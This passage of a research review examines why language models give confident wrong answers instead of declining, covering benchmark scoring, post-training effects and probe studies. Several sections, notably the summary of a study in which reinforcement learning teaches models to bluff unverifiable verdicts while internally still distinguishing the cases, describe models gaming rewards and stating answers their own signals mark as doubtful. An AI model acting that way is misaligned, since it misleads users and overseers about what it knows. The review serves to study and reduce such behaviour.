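Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the choice of benchmark affects what a model can do. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to examples from chosen benchmarks. Models trained on data selected for the standard benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader abilities, while models trained on data selected for 39 other benchmarks remained competitive on the standard ones. The experiment varied the content of the tests but not the credit for abstaining, so it doesn't show that a new scoring rule would make a model more willing to decline to answer.

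The SimpleQA results also show that accuracy-only tests don't force developers to build models that guess. With no scoring rule in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, although their developers faced the same public benchmarks. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, while GPT-5's rose by only 0.01. Claude had therefore given up about 9 percentage points of accuracy on this test by declining questions. The incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe is real, but Anthropic partly resisted it by releasing a model that declines this often.

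Ravikumar helps explain this by separating three influences on a model: the reward during training, the selection of models by benchmark scores, and the developer's product decisions. Changing a benchmark affects model selection, but it affects the training reward only if developers also train on that benchmark. Ravikumar calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong if the aim is only to reduce guessing, since Claude already declined to answer often when most benchmarks gave it no credit for doing so.

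A controlled experiment could measure how much selection matters. Researchers would post-train many versions of one base model with different data and methods. Over several rounds of selection, they would keep the most accurate versions in one line and the versions that score best under a penalty for wrong answers in the other. They would then ask both lines new questions without stating a scoring rule, because users rarely state one. If the accuracy line guessed more, selection by test score would be the cause. Comparing the lines' accuracy when both answer the same share of questions would show whether the penalised line had become better at identifying which of its answers are likely to be right, or only more cautious. It might become only more cautious, because selection can only favour abilities that some of the candidates already have.

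Changes to real leaderboards offer weaker but more realistic evidence. Version 4 of the Artificial Analysis index weighted accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at 6.25% each when it was introduced, as VentureBeat reported in *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. At the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer in 88% of the cases where it didn't know the right one. A later Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a rate of 4%, the lowest on the current version of the test.

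The timing fits the selection argument, but other changes could explain the drop. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and Google may have had its own reasons to want a more cautious model. A simple version of the argument would also need avoiding hallucination to have gained weight relative to accuracy, but in June Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights from equal to 8% for accuracy and 4% for avoiding hallucination. The case for a causal effect would be stronger if developers who advertise their position on the index had reduced guessing more than those who don't, and if the difference also appeared on factual questions that no leaderboard uses.

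## Does post-training teach models to bluff?

Benchmark scores influence which version of a model a developer keeps. Post-training affects a model's behavior more directly because its examples and rewards change the model itself. It could teach a model to give unwarranted answers if fine-tuning examples state facts the model didn't learn in pretraining, if human raters prefer confident replies, or if reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers.

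Here, "bluffing" means giving an answer that the model's own internal signal indicates is probably wrong. If training makes a model lose a fact and leaves no internal sign of the loss, the resulting error is a mistake rather than a bluff.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In 2023 the researcher John Schulman and others conjectured that fine-tuning a model on facts absent from its pretraining data teaches it to hallucinate in general. For example, fine-tuning on biographies of people who never appeared in that data rewards the model for stating their birthdays without any basis.

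Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer to any of ten prompts with different worked examples, even when they sampled 16 answers to each. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell only once it had learned them. When all the training facts were unknown, the model still got 95.6% of well-known test facts right if training stopped at the best point, but only 55.8% after it had memorised the whole training set. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews controlled studies which found that training on unknown facts also increases hallucination in long-form text.

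Training on questions like "Where is X located?" also caused errors on questions like "Who founded Y?", so Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of answering without grounds. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

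Both versions trained the model to assert things it hadn't known, so if the damage came from a general habit of making things up, it should have been similar in both. With a million realistic names, however, accuracy on real places that the model had known fell by 39 percentage points, whereas with random labels it fell by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real ones. In the main experiment, which used real facts, a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier outputs reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

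This is good evidence that fine-tuning makes models forget, which is a loss of knowledge, not a bluff. But Kaplan and colleagues measured the damage only on facts the model had known beforehand. A habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions the model could never answer, so their experiments don't rule it out.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and made the correct option B or C in every unfamiliar training example. On unfamiliar test questions, the model then split its answers between B and C. It had learned the best blind guess for questions it couldn't answer, and used it whenever a question was unfamiliar.

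The same method can teach abstention. When Kang and colleagues labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model's abstentions did not depend on familiarity. The model could therefore use a signal of familiarity, and the labels determined its policy for responding to that signal.

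Gekhman and colleagues found something similar when half of their training facts were unknown to the model and they relabelled those facts "I don't know". Per 100 test questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36, and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22. Wrong answers fell far more than right ones, as they did for Model C in the invented example.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less able to act on what it knows about its own limits. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, and it became much worse at declining questions with false premises. Probes fitted to the model before fine-tuning still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions afterwards. Just 60 steps of honesty training restored much of the lost behaviour, which suggests that the model did not have to relearn the distinction.

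Shi and colleagues also reset selected neurons to their earlier values, with small adjustments. This repair made the model's refusals more selective on most test sets. Before the repair, the model refused questions about non-existent concepts 14 percentage points more often than answerable questions. Afterward, the gap was 36 points. It also widened on three other test sets, but shrank from 23 to 18 points on the false-premise questions.

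### Raters and reward models that dislike hedging

Developers often ask people to compare pairs of replies, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the raters prefer a confident tone, or the reward model gives it higher scores, the chatbot can learn to adopt that tone.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model scored different ways of expressing certainty. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with a phrase stressing certainty scored 0.82, and hedged statements scored −1.86. Human raters similarly rejected hedges but did not favour expressions of certainty. A hallucination such as "Kalai was born on 3 July" is a plain statement, so it benefits from this preference without sounding especially confident.

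A rater who knows an answer is right has good reason to dislike a needless hedge, so these averages don't show that false confidence earns higher ratings. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) provides better evidence. It attached different confidence scores to otherwise identical replies and found that reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher confidence score. This held whether the benchmark labeled the reply the better or the worse of a pair. A chatbot trained on such rewards would get higher rewards for reporting high confidence whether or not it was right.

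Reward models may also lack the facts they need to judge a reply. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether answers were correct. When the unfamiliar training examples contained only correct answers, the reward models tended to predict that any unfamiliar answer was correct. When those examples contained only wrong answers, the reward models tended to predict that any unfamiliar answer was wrong. A reward model of the first kind would give a high score to a chatbot's invented biography of an obscure person. Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved factual accuracy more when the reward model avoided overestimating unfamiliar answers.

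These incentives encourage a chatbot to keep its internal signal out of its wording, but not to lose the signal. This could happen through the policy or the readout, and scores for finished replies can't distinguish the two. Both studies of tone are from 2024, so current reward models may behave differently.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. This method has produced large gains in reasoning, but the usual reward, like an accuracy-only benchmark, gives no credit for "I don't know".

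Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models in this way on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers. They then tested the models on problems with missing or contradictory information. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell.

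*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have, even in mathematics and science. But developers had fine-tuned both models on written examples of reasoning, so the 24% figure does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

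Kirichenko and colleagues obtained more direct evidence from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences mostly improved abstention, so preference training doesn't always make a model less willing to abstain. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, made abstention worse.

The reasoning models expressed doubt more often in their written working than in their final answers. Some of this doubt was indiscriminate, so the gap is not simply a readout failure. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the working as abstentions, the models also "abstained" on more questions that they should have answered. A prompt describing when to abstain worked better, raising abstention without a significant increase in needless refusals. The models therefore had some ability to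 recognise when to abstain that they did not use by default.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained probes on the models' activations to tell whether a maths problem had an answer. By the end of the models' reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. Yet one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, declined only 17% of the unanswerable problems. When they monitored the signal during reasoning and prompted the model to abstain if the signal was strong enough, it declined 61% of the unanswerable problems, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about 1 percentage point. Most of its failures to abstain were therefore not due to a missing signal.

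Changing the reward can reverse much of the damage. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable problems on the test where it had declined 8%, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Song and colleagues infer that such models learn to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the factual test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

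Later work has kept this approach. *Abstain-R1* (2026) fine-tunes a small model on a roughly equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, then trains it with reinforcement learning on Song and colleagues' data. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) changes the reward for the reasoning itself. Its result fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that letting s1 reason for longer raised accuracy but did not improve abstention and sometimes worsened it.

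### When a bluff always pays

A guess at a maths answer earns a reward only if it is right, but a bluff is more attractive when nobody can check it. For example, tests can prove that a program is faulty but not that it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used this asymmetry in *Honesty Is a Race* to work out when reinforcement learning makes a model bluff.

In their code task, a model reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. Answering "correct" earns b points without any check, while answering "buggy" earns r points only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. When the function is faulty, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and always earn b points, or make an honest attempt by answering "buggy" and earn r points with probability p, its success rate at finding a failing input.

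The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. A bluff earns b and an attempt earns p × r on average. In any group that contains both, training therefore tends to strengthen the attempts if p × r is larger than b, and the bluffs if it is smaller. This gives a simple test, which uses the value of p before training:

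honesty survives if pr/b > 1

With a success rate of 0.77 and 0.6 points for a bluff, a successful attempt has to earn more than about 0.78 points.

The simple test ignores functions that really are correct. On these, training rightly strengthens the verdict "correct", and some of that push carries over to the faulty functions because the same network judges both. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest exactly when

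p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards faulty functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the correct functions. κ depends on s, which measures how strongly an update on one kind of function moves the verdict on the other kind, relative to its effect on its own kind. W_o and W_t measure how undecided the model still is on correct and faulty functions, and c is how much less the wrong verdict earns on a correct function. As the model settles on "correct" for the correct functions, W_o and κ shrink, and the condition approaches the simple test with the model's current success rate in place of its starting one.

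### The checker and the lottery

Most of the experiments used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model earns 1 point for "derivable" with a valid proof, b for "derivable" without one, and r for "underivable" with a correct list of everything that does follow. A program could check both verdicts, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproved claims to imitate the code task. When they rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest.

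They compared this checker with a lottery that rewarded "underivable" at random, whether or not the model's list was right. The lottery gave the reward as often as the starting model's lists would have passed the check. Both methods therefore gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more if the model improved. For puzzles with two-step proofs, the table shows the share of underivable puzzles that a 3-billion-parameter model called underivable at the end of training.

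| pr/b at the start | Checker | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in three runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

When the ratio started well above or well below 1, the two rewards gave the same outcome. When it started just below 1, training at first reinforced bluffing under both rewards, but under the checker the model's lists also got better. In the runs that started at 0.95, its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which pushed the ratio above 1 before honest attempts had died out. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the loss of honest attempts. Under the lottery, the model had no incentive to improve its lists, so honest attempts could not recover.

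Before training on harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov also recorded a prediction that each checker run had a 4–13% chance of ending honest and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checker runs ended honest, though they finished at 20–47%, and all three lottery runs finished below 1%.

Across all seven conditions, one of which rewarded "I don't know" on school mathematics, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The results for the two code models were less clear-cut, as the full condition predicts. At a ratio of 1.25, one of them fell from calling 66% of faulty functions buggy to 0%, and had recovered only to 39% after 100 steps. At a ratio of 3, both models found most of the bugs, but the reward for answering "buggy" was so high that they also learned to give that answer for correct code. They called only 45% and 52% of correct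 functions correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

Introducing the reward for bluffs later in training can prevent some of this. On the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with rewards only for valid proofs and lists, then added the reward for bluffs. The model ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for a model given the same reward for bluffs without the initial training.

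### What the collapsed models still represented

Before any reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's activations on the two-step puzzles to distinguish derivable goals from underivable ones. They then applied the unchanged probe to ten models whose honesty had collapsed during training. These models called almost every underivable goal derivable, but the probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. Because the probe was fitted before training, it relied on the same direction in the activations, not on a new pattern that training might have introduced. This is direct evidence that a reward can change a model's answers while leaving intact the distinction it represents internally.

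The activations for underivable puzzles did move towards the "derivable" side, so the probe's original cutoff now misclassified 55–98% of them. The activations still distinguished these puzzles from derivable ones, however. Bottman and Oblomkov had also found that, before reinforcement learning, a training step moved the verdict on every puzzle by about the same amount, as if it shifted one shared bias. Together these results suggest that the reward mainly damaged the policy, by moving the point at which the model says "derivable".

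The experiments were small, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters trained for at most 200 steps. Many of the thresholds rest on one run on each side, and the probe result covers only the two-step puzzles. The exact threshold also depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, which would move the threshold for the model in the table from pr/b = 1 to r = b.

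More importantly, these results may not carry over to hallucination, because the models bluffed about proofs and bugs. Each puzzle contained all the information needed to solve it, so the model could represent the right answer while giving the wrong one. A model that never learned Kalai's birthday has no right date to represent, so the most it could retain through training is a sign that it is guessing.

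Researchers could test whether post-training teaches bluffing by fitting a probe that predicts whether a model's factual answers are right, freezing it, and then training the model with a reward based only on accuracy. If the model abstained less but the probe's AUROC held steady, training would have taught it to bluff about facts. If the AUROC fell as well, training would have damaged the signal, or at least moved it where the frozen probe could not detect it.

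## Do models hold signs of error that their answers do not show?

A model can bluff only if its activations or output probabilities mark an answer as doubtful. Researchers have looked for signs of doubt by asking models to grade their own answers, by comparing a model's answers to the same question, and by training probes on activations. All three methods can distinguish many wrong answers from right ones, even when both are worded with equal confidence. It is harder to show that the model itself could have acted on the difference.

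### Asking a model to grade its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. Their measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

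The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. On short-answer questions, grading improved further when the prompt also showed other answers the model had given. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

Two side experiments by Kadavath and colleagues may help explain why models don't abstain. In the first, they replaced one option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing the new option. These models had no post-training, so some reluctance to reject all the concrete answers probably comes from pretraining. The second experiment examined models trained on human feedback. Their probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single rescaling largely fixed this on three tests. The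 feedback training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

P(True) estimates whether a particular answer is correct. A second measure, P(IK), for "I know", estimates whether the model will get a question right before any answer exists. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained an extra output on the network to predict how often the answers were right. P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, although the training questions included no documents.

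This training adjusted the whole network, not just the new output, so the result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but the base model may not have held that prediction beforehand. P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, the team compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's.

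### Comparing several answers

DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai suggest a simpler test, which is to ask repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. A direct comparison of the wording would exaggerate the variation, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sampled ten answers and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then calculated

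semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings it is 0.69, and if all ten differ it is 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, P(True) 0.70, and a classifier trained on the models' hidden states 0.69. Semantic entropy needs no labels marking which answers are correct. But it cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time, and Farquhar and colleagues designed it only for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

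The consistency check that removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA works on the same principle, so the finding extends to recent commercial models. But neither method shows whether a single reply contains any sign of the instability.

### Reading the activations

Researchers can look for these signs with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one to detect false statements, and many similar studies followed. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which word's activations it uses. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the signal is strongest at "Hartford", whereas earlier studies had mostly used the last word of the reply or of the question.

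The table shows AUROC on trivia questions for two open models from Mistral and Meta. Orgad and colleagues count every error as a hallucination and leave out refusals.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Lowest output score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
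| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The third row shows that some of the signal is present before the model writes anything, early enough to affect whether it answers. Probe position may also partly explain why the trained classifier in the semantic entropy study, which used only a final hidden state, performed poorly.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to predict that pattern from the activations behind a single answer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84–0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, so the activations behind one confident answer, such as "3 July", can indicate that it is one of many possible guesses. The probes did much worse, at 0.59–0.67, on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

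Finally, the team used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30–40 percentage points for some kinds of error. The largest gains came where the model showed no preference for the right answer, so the probe could sometimes use the model's activations to pick out a right answer that the model usually didn't give.

### Right answers that never come out

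Picking out a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. I can be 99.7% confident that a stranger's birthday isn't 3 July and still have no idea when it is. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether models represent the right answer itself. For each question, it paired every right candidate answer with every wrong one. Its measure of knowledge, K, is the share of these pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a scoring method based on its activations gives a higher K than any method based on its output probabilities.

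For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two right candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

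The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score over about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate when the researchers added it to the list.

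This hidden knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest from 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Even if the right answer had always been among the samples, this method would have reached only 32%, so the remaining errors can't all be failures to express what the model knows.

Hidden knowledge also differs from hidden doubt. Hidden knowledge shows that some errors come from failed retrieval rather than a missing fact, but to abstain, a model needs a signal that is comparable across questions. A score can rank the candidate answers to each question perfectly and still be useless for deciding which questions to decline.

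### Confident wording and stated confidence

If a model's answers vary, an honest reply should be hedged accordingly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured whether this happens. For a reply with one claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict the claim. Faithfulness is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two. Suppose a model states without hedging that Kalai was born on 3 July, and 19 of the 20 further answers give other dates. Decisiveness is then 1, confidence is 0.05, and faithfulness is 0.05. If the model had hedged so heavily that a reader would give the date only a 10% probability, faithfulness would be 0.95.

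Yona and colleagues averaged these scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Five models from the GPT and Gemini families scored 0.52–0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and none of them hedged. Instructions to express uncertainty helped some models, and Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on questions about obscure subjects. But its score fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included worked examples. The hedges that appeared were only weakly related to confidence.

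Those models are now old, but in 2026 Yona and colleagues still judged language models to be poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully. Training can do better than prompting. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tuned OLMo2 13B, an open model, to add hedges that matched its confidence, and the tuned model scored 0.78–0.80. A model's wording can therefore match its confidence if training rewards it for doing so.

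Stated numerical confidence has similar faults, at least in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3–9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter model on degraded images. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including one where only 22% of its answers were right. A confidence measure taken from inside the model detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82–0.99, though each condition had only about 100 images.

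A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence even when both carry the same information about error. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was right 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93, and 44% when it stated 0.75. A probe cut the average calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044. But someone who knew the model's record could correct much of the overconfidence by rescaling the stated numbers, without looking inside the model.

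### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

Chatbots have been through post-training, so it is hard to tell whether they lost the habit of expressing doubt or never had it. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied the question by training a small model (318 million parameters) from scratch on Classical Chinese texts, with no post-training. They gave it openings about real historical events, invented events, and real events with an invented detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flight.

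Perplexity is lower for text to which a model assigns higher probability. Across 92 story openings of each kind, average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for the mixtures. The model nonetheless continued the false stories as fluently as the true ones. For example, when an opening said that the explorer Zhang Qian returned from India with the art of flight, one continuation began "The Emperor was greatly pleased".

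Chen and colleagues also followed the model through seven stages of training. The ratio of its perplexity on invented events to its perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50, but it expressed doubt about unfamiliar subjects in about 2% to 8% of replies throughout, with no upward trend. It expressed doubt more often about familiar subjects (8.3% of the time) than unfamiliar ones (3.5%). In Classical Chinese texts, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. The model copied this convention, which illustrates the problem with adding "I don't know" to pretraining text.

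The evidence that knowledge grew during training is the weakest part of the study, because it comes from only three openings of each kind. Even at the end of training, the difference between real and invented events in that small set could easily have been chance. The larger set was tested only on the finished model. The study also measured perplexity on the researchers' text, not on the model's answers, and invented events may simply contain rarer combinations of words. Still, seven English and Japanese base models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same lack of useful hedging. At least in small models, then, next-word training can produce a signal of unfamiliarity without connecting it to "I don't know".

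### Does a readable signal belong to the model?

Information that a probe can decode from a model may not affect whether the model answers. Researchers train the probe on thousands of answers they have marked right or wrong, and the model never received those marks. Similarly, software might detect an illness in a recording of someone's voice even if the speaker doesn't know about the illness.

The probe may also have learned something other than correctness. Studies such as Azaria and Mitchell's pair true answers with fabricated ones, and Gekhman and colleagues warn that a probe trained on such pairs could learn which text the model finds likely. They instead used wrong answers that the model itself had generated. In their most extreme cases, the probe ranked an answer at the top even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts. Likelihood does not easily explain this, because a probe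 that tracked likelihood would have ranked that answer near the bottom.

Another possibility is that the visible text gives the error away. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models write free-form answers, a classifier using ten features of the text can match or beat probes. To exclude such clues, they gave models logic problems with a proposed conclusion and allowed only "YES" or "NO" as a reply. They then compared a probe with the model's output margin, the difference between its scores for the two words. The comparison separates the same three faults as the competing explanations of hallucination:

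| Probe | Output margin | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The cutoff between YES and NO (policy) |
| Good | Near chance | The link from activations to output (readout) |
| Poor | Poor | The signal itself |

Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, replied "YES" to all 1,200 problems, half of which had a false conclusion. A probe separated true from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the output margin alone reached 0.89. The output therefore contained nearly all of the information, but the cutoff for answering "YES" was badly placed. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

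Villuri and colleagues conclude that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores. That fits the collapsed puzzle models in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, whose cutoff had also moved. The conclusion is less convincing for facts recalled from memory, because the logic problems contained everything needed to solve them, and the probes in *Inside-Out* beat every output-based score they were compared with. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports mixed results for fifteen models, looking only at the half of each test on which a model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 39% of those confident answers were wrong, and probes beat the model's own confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30 in AUROC, depending on the type of probe. Probes added little on tests where confident answers were usually right.

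A probe might also recognise hard questions without detecting anything about the particular model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's errors from another model's activations. On full test sets, this usually worked about as well as using the model's own activations, partly because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On questions that only one of them got right, a model's own activations predicted its errors about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. The factual advantage grew from earlier to later layers, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact.

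That is a small amount of private information, but self-knowledge in the sense used here doesn't have to be private. A person can decline to guess a stranger's birthday because such facts are obscure, without searching their memory first, and a model could abstain on the same grounds. The result does show that a high probe score doesn't prove the model has checked its own memory.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the signal. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trained probes to detect whether a model was working from corrupted input, stresses that decoding a model's state is different from predicting its behaviour. P(True) and semantic entropy avoid part of the problem because they get the information from the model's own outputs, without a probe trained on thousands of labels. But they require extra questions or answers, so they show that a larger system could use the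 information, not that it shaped the original reply. Only an experiment that changes the activations and observes the effect on the answer can show that the model uses the signal.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, made such changes while comparing six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, including negated statements, but several base models' answers didn't reflect this until post-training corrected them. In a second task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average, although probes still separated the texts well. Some models tended to rate the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. A badly placed cutoff can't explain this, because moving a cutoff doesn't change which texts are rated higher.

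Laubrock exchanged activations between versions of a model and traced much of the change to the positions after the text, where the model turns what it has read into an answer. The new connection could also be narrow. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed those of chat messages. Neither task involves recalling facts, but if abstention training works the same way, a model could learn to use its internal signs of error correctly on one kind of question and wrongly on another.

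## What happens inside a model when it answers instead of declining?

Several teams have changed models' activations to test whether internal signs of doubt affect their answers. They found that internal signals of familiarity and confidence affect whether a model answers, but can be a poor guide to whether it knows the fact.

### A default to decline

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, Haiku, which had no information about Batkin, continued with "Pickleball", the kind of guess that next-word training produces. When a user asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that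 name.

To find out what made the difference, the team needed units that were easier to interpret than single neurons, which each take part in many unrelated tasks. They trained a replacement model that approximates Haiku's computation using 30 million simpler units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. The traces give only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the team tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

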